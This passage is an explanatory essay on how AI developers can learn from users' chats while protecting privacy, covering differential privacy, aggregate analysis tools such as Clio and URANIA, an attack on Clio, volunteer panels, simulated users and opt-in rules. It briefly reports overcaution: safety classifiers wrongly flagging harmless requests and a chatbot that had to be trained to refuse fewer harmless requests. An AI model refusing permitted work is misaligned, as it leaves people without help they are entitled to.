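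A developer could avoid much of this damage by pretraining on public text and using differential privacy only to fine-tune on chats. Ramesh and colleagues tested private fine-tuning on a model with six billion weights, using Wikipedia articles newer than its pretraining data. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about AI topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning gave only 33.8% with *ε* = 16 and 31.6% with *ε* = 8. Private fine-tuning did not significantly damage the model's existing knowledge.

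In a smaller experiment, models trained on invented facts with *ε* at 13 or below learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Noise is harder to overcome in a small dataset, so a company with millions of chats should get better results.

Private training therefore works better for alignment lessons that appear in many users' chats than for rare ones. A model that can already identify warfarin and ibuprofen as a dangerous combination could learn from many users to mention the danger sooner. It would have trouble learning about a failure that only a dozen people had reported, and finding such failures is one of the best reasons to use real chats. Small groups' preferences would probably have less influence on the model for the same reason.

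#### Protecting only the judgement

Hiding which reply a user preferred takes much less noise than hiding the whole chat. In the simplest method, software randomly reverses some of the recorded preferences, so no single record shows for certain what the user chose. With *ε* = 1, it reverses each one with probability 1 / (1 + *e*), or about 27%. If 80% of users prefer reply A, the altered records show about 64%, and a developer who knows the reversal rate can work back to 80%.

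*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary preference training across several tests and model families. Its method protects single records but leaves protecting all of a user's records to future work. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that protecting the judgement does not prevent leaks from the text, which is a bigger drawback for Ruth. She probably wouldn't mind people knowing that she disliked an answer, but she might mind them knowing what she takes.

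### Learning from groups of chats

If a developer mainly needs to know what people ask and where its model fails, it can analyse chats without training on them. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each chat and leaves out private details. Ruth's might become "asks whether a painkiller is safe with a blood thinner".
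2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones together.
3. It discards any group with too few chats or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.

To measure Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones. Accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, which the researchers think was partly because Claude was evasive when writing the test chats. People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and found 96% accurate. The most common error was leaving out some of the requests in a long chat that covered several subjects.

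Anthropic ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations to measure how much private information leaked through. About 10% of the raw chats contained it, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. These figures also rely on a model's judgment, though that model had scored 98% on a separate test of 1,237 examples.

These safeguards rely on models following instructions rather than on a mathematical limit, so a determined attacker may extract more than an ordinary test suggests. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical chats. The attack identified the illness of about 26% of targets when Clio analysed 1,000 chats and 2% when it analysed 100,000.

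Anthropic considers such an attack on its own system, now called Anthropic Insights, possible but impractical. It hired outside testers before publishing results from the system in August 2026. According to the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. The team did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

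Larger minimum group sizes protect people better but hide more failures. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 chats and the minimum group size is 50. Clio would have to process about five million chats to expect 50 cases, and it would have to put them all in the same group. At the researchers' 2024 estimate of $48.81 per 100,000 chats, the run would cost only about $2,400. But Clio would never describe a disaster that occurred in only one conversation, however many chats it processed.

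For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum sizes and the final check, and a few authorised employees can trace results back to accounts, so the low leakage figures don't apply to this use. Still, Clio has helped Anthropic find errors in its safety classifiers, which wrongly flagged job applications, questions about network security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

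#### When nobody can check the chats

The privacy protection also makes mistakes harder to notice. In a 2026 pilot, three research groups each used Anthropic Insights to study about 250,000 conversations that they couldn't read. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch. For example, if a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the tool will report a fault even where there wasn't one. A developer that trained its next model to fix these imaginary faults could make the model worse.

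*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a comparable tool, built by Google, with a mathematical privacy guarantee. The tool applies differential privacy to the grouping of conversations and to the keywords describing each group. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used it on 2.1 million Gemini conversations, with a total *ε* of at most 0.04, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...* One conversation could therefore change the probability of any published result by only about 4%, apart from the additive term *δ*.

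Training a language model with such a small privacy budget would ruin it, but these results remain usable because counting needs far less detail than training. The researchers reported, for instance, what share of each group asked to change a background or remove an object. The privacy guarantee covers what Google's analysts and the public see. Google still stored the conversations, and its software processed each one.

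A developer can turn patterns like these into training data. Before Anthropic changed its default in 2025, an employee quoted by Willison described how the company was making Claude refuse fewer harmless requests. It looked at which topics people raised, then hired people to write examples on those topics and generated others with a model. This method preserves the subject of a chat but can lose the unusual detail that caused the failure. In Ruth's case, the writers would be given the topic "painkillers and blood thinners" but might not learn that her pharmacist had to correct the chatbot.

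### Volunteers and simulated users

Volunteers' chats contain details that summaries lose, and the developer has permission to read them, but they may not closely resemble other users' chats.

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding made up between 15% and 25% of conversations in each, and it was also a leading use of Claude. The two collections otherwise differed a good deal. WildChat included many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what a model could or would do, including a large group of requests for sexual, hateful and abusive text.

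The difference caused problems in Anthropic's pilot. Researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic describes WildChat as more casual and creative. OpenAI still got rough estimates of most failure rates from the same collection, so donated chats can be useful even when their mix of subjects doesn't match real use.

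A company could build a better panel than WildChat by inviting its own users at random. It could pay them, let them withhold individual chats, and compare the topics of their chats with an aggregate analysis of all users' chats. Suppose 100,000 people agreed and each had 20 chats a month. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 chats would turn up about 200 times a month, and one that occurs once in ten million about twice a year. At $10 per person per month, the panel would cost $12 million a year, which a large AI company could easily afford.

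Panel members might still keep their most private questions to themselves or ask another chatbot. Interviews can fill some of that gap. Anthropic interviews volunteers through a separate programme and may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Interviewees can say that they regretted following some advice, which chat logs seldom record.

Simulated users expose nobody, and developers can produce as many as they like. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of these simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback, while people's judgements were more nuanced. Simulators built on more capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

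*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reviews earlier research that found ordinary chatbots make poor stand-ins for users because they are predictable, cooperative and well organised. A simulated Ruth would probably list all her medicines in the first message. The real Ruth might mention the warfarin in her third message, or only after the chatbot had given her a wrong answer. An assistant trained on the simulated version would get too little practice at asking for missing facts.

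*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons between real and simulated users are still scarce. Until there are more, simulated users are safest for giving a model practice with problems that the developer has already found in real use. They are a poor way to estimate how often those problems happen or whether people are satisfied.

A developer could make simulators more realistic by training them on real chats, but the simulators could then memorize and repeat those chats. If the developer trained them with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee would also cover every conversation they generated, because later processing can't weaken it. But the simulators would lose some of the unusual behaviour the developer wanted them to learn.

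### Keeping chats on the device or in secure hardware

If Ruth runs a model on her own computer, her chat doesn't have to reach a company. Then no contractor can read it, no court can order a provider to preserve it, and nobody can steal it from a provider's servers. King and colleagues recommend open-weight models, which anyone can download, partly for this reason. But the strongest models need far more computing power than a laptop has, so Ruth might get a worse answer about her medicines.

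A developer can learn from chats that stay on a user's device only if the device sends something back. In federated learning, each device calculates how its chats would change the model and sends only those changes to the developer, which combines them. This avoids collecting the text, but the changes can still reveal some of it, so the developer usually needs to add noise too.

A related approach splits fine-tuning between the user's device and the company's servers. The device converts text into lists of numbers and adds noise before sending them. In *PrivTune* (2025), attacks that tried to recover the text from these numbers succeeded about 10% of the time, and the model's performance fell by 3.33%. That is a good result for a single method, but 10% is still high for sensitive text such as a medical history.

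Secure hardware lets people use a large model on a remote server without trusting whoever runs the server. The chip isolates a program from the rest of the machine and keeps its data encrypted in memory. It also produces a signed record of the code running on it, which the user's device can check before sending anything. King and colleagues give the example of Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models this way. If the hardware works, neither an employee nor someone who breaks into the rest of the server can read the chat.

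Protected hardware does not by itself determine whether the company trains on chats, because training can run inside the same hardware. A model trained there on Ruth's chat could then be released to the public, even if no employee had seen what she wrote. She is protected from training only if the approved code deletes her chat after replying and someone competent has checked that it does.

The hardware could be more useful for enforcing a limited permission. Ruth might agree to let a company use her chat for an aggregate count or for differentially private training, and her device could refuse to send the chat to a server running code that does anything else. At present she has to trust the company to apply the noise correctly, and users can't see a mistake in a privacy calculation.

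None of these methods solves the problem of withdrawing data later. King and colleagues mention models from the Allen Institute for AI that let data owners decide when their data is active in the model. That could suit a hospital or newspaper with a large collection of data, but it seems much less practical for hundreds of millions of people with a few chats each.

### Making training opt-in

King and colleagues want lawmakers to require opt-in, but they don't estimate how many chats a company would lose or how the remaining data would differ.

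For the largest companies, a shortage of data looks like the weaker objection to training only on volunteers. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025. If only 2% of them had agreed to training, OpenAI would have had 14 million volunteers, more than 10,000 times as many people as supplied the follow-up messages in Jin's experiments. Shortages would be more serious for smaller groups. If a chatbot had 50,000 users who wrote in Welsh, the same rate would leave 1,000. A start-up with few users might not get enough data, which would strengthen the companies that already have the most data.

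The skew is a more serious problem. Losing 5% of users has little effect on an average, but when 98% are missing, the average is off by nearly the full difference between them and the volunteers. The volunteers might be unusually trusting, enthusiastic about AI or short of money. A model trained on their approval could suit them but annoy other users.

Opt-in data would be skewed, but so is opt-out data, which already leaves out most business use and whatever people are too wary to type. Under an opt-in rule, a company could also recruit users from underrepresented groups, which it could hardly do under an opt-out rule because the missing users have already refused. It could identify those groups through an aggregate analysis of everyone's chats. Some people would object to that as well, so the analysis ought to have its own setting.

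A 2% rate may also be far too low, because a company could ask everyone directly, with two equal buttons, instead of leaving people to find a switch in a menu. Companies would then have a strong incentive to word the question persuasively, as app makers do around Apple's tracking prompt. If a law required opt-in but didn't regulate the wording, many users could agree without understanding much more than they do now.

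Fairness is another argument for training on users' chats unless they opt out. If volunteers' chats make a chatbot safer, all its users benefit, including those who contributed nothing, so too few people may volunteer. That is a good reason to pay volunteers, but it justifies training by default only if payment, free access and a clear request all fail to attract enough people.

A company could test whether training only on chats from users who opt in makes a model worse, without changing anyone's settings. It could ask a random group of users, in neutral wording, whether it may train on their chats. It could then train one small model on chats from those who agreed and another on the same number of chats collected under its current default. If a representative panel liked the two models equally well, and both did equally well on safety tests, the skew in opt-in data would matter less than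 the companies fear. If the first model did clearly worse, the companies would have evidence for opt-out that their public arguments currently lack.

Even a strict opt-in rule would give the pharmacist no say, because Ruth can agree to training only on her own behalf. King and colleagues also recommend that developers filter personal data out of chats by default, whichever consent rule applies. That filtering would matter more for him than Ruth's consent setting.
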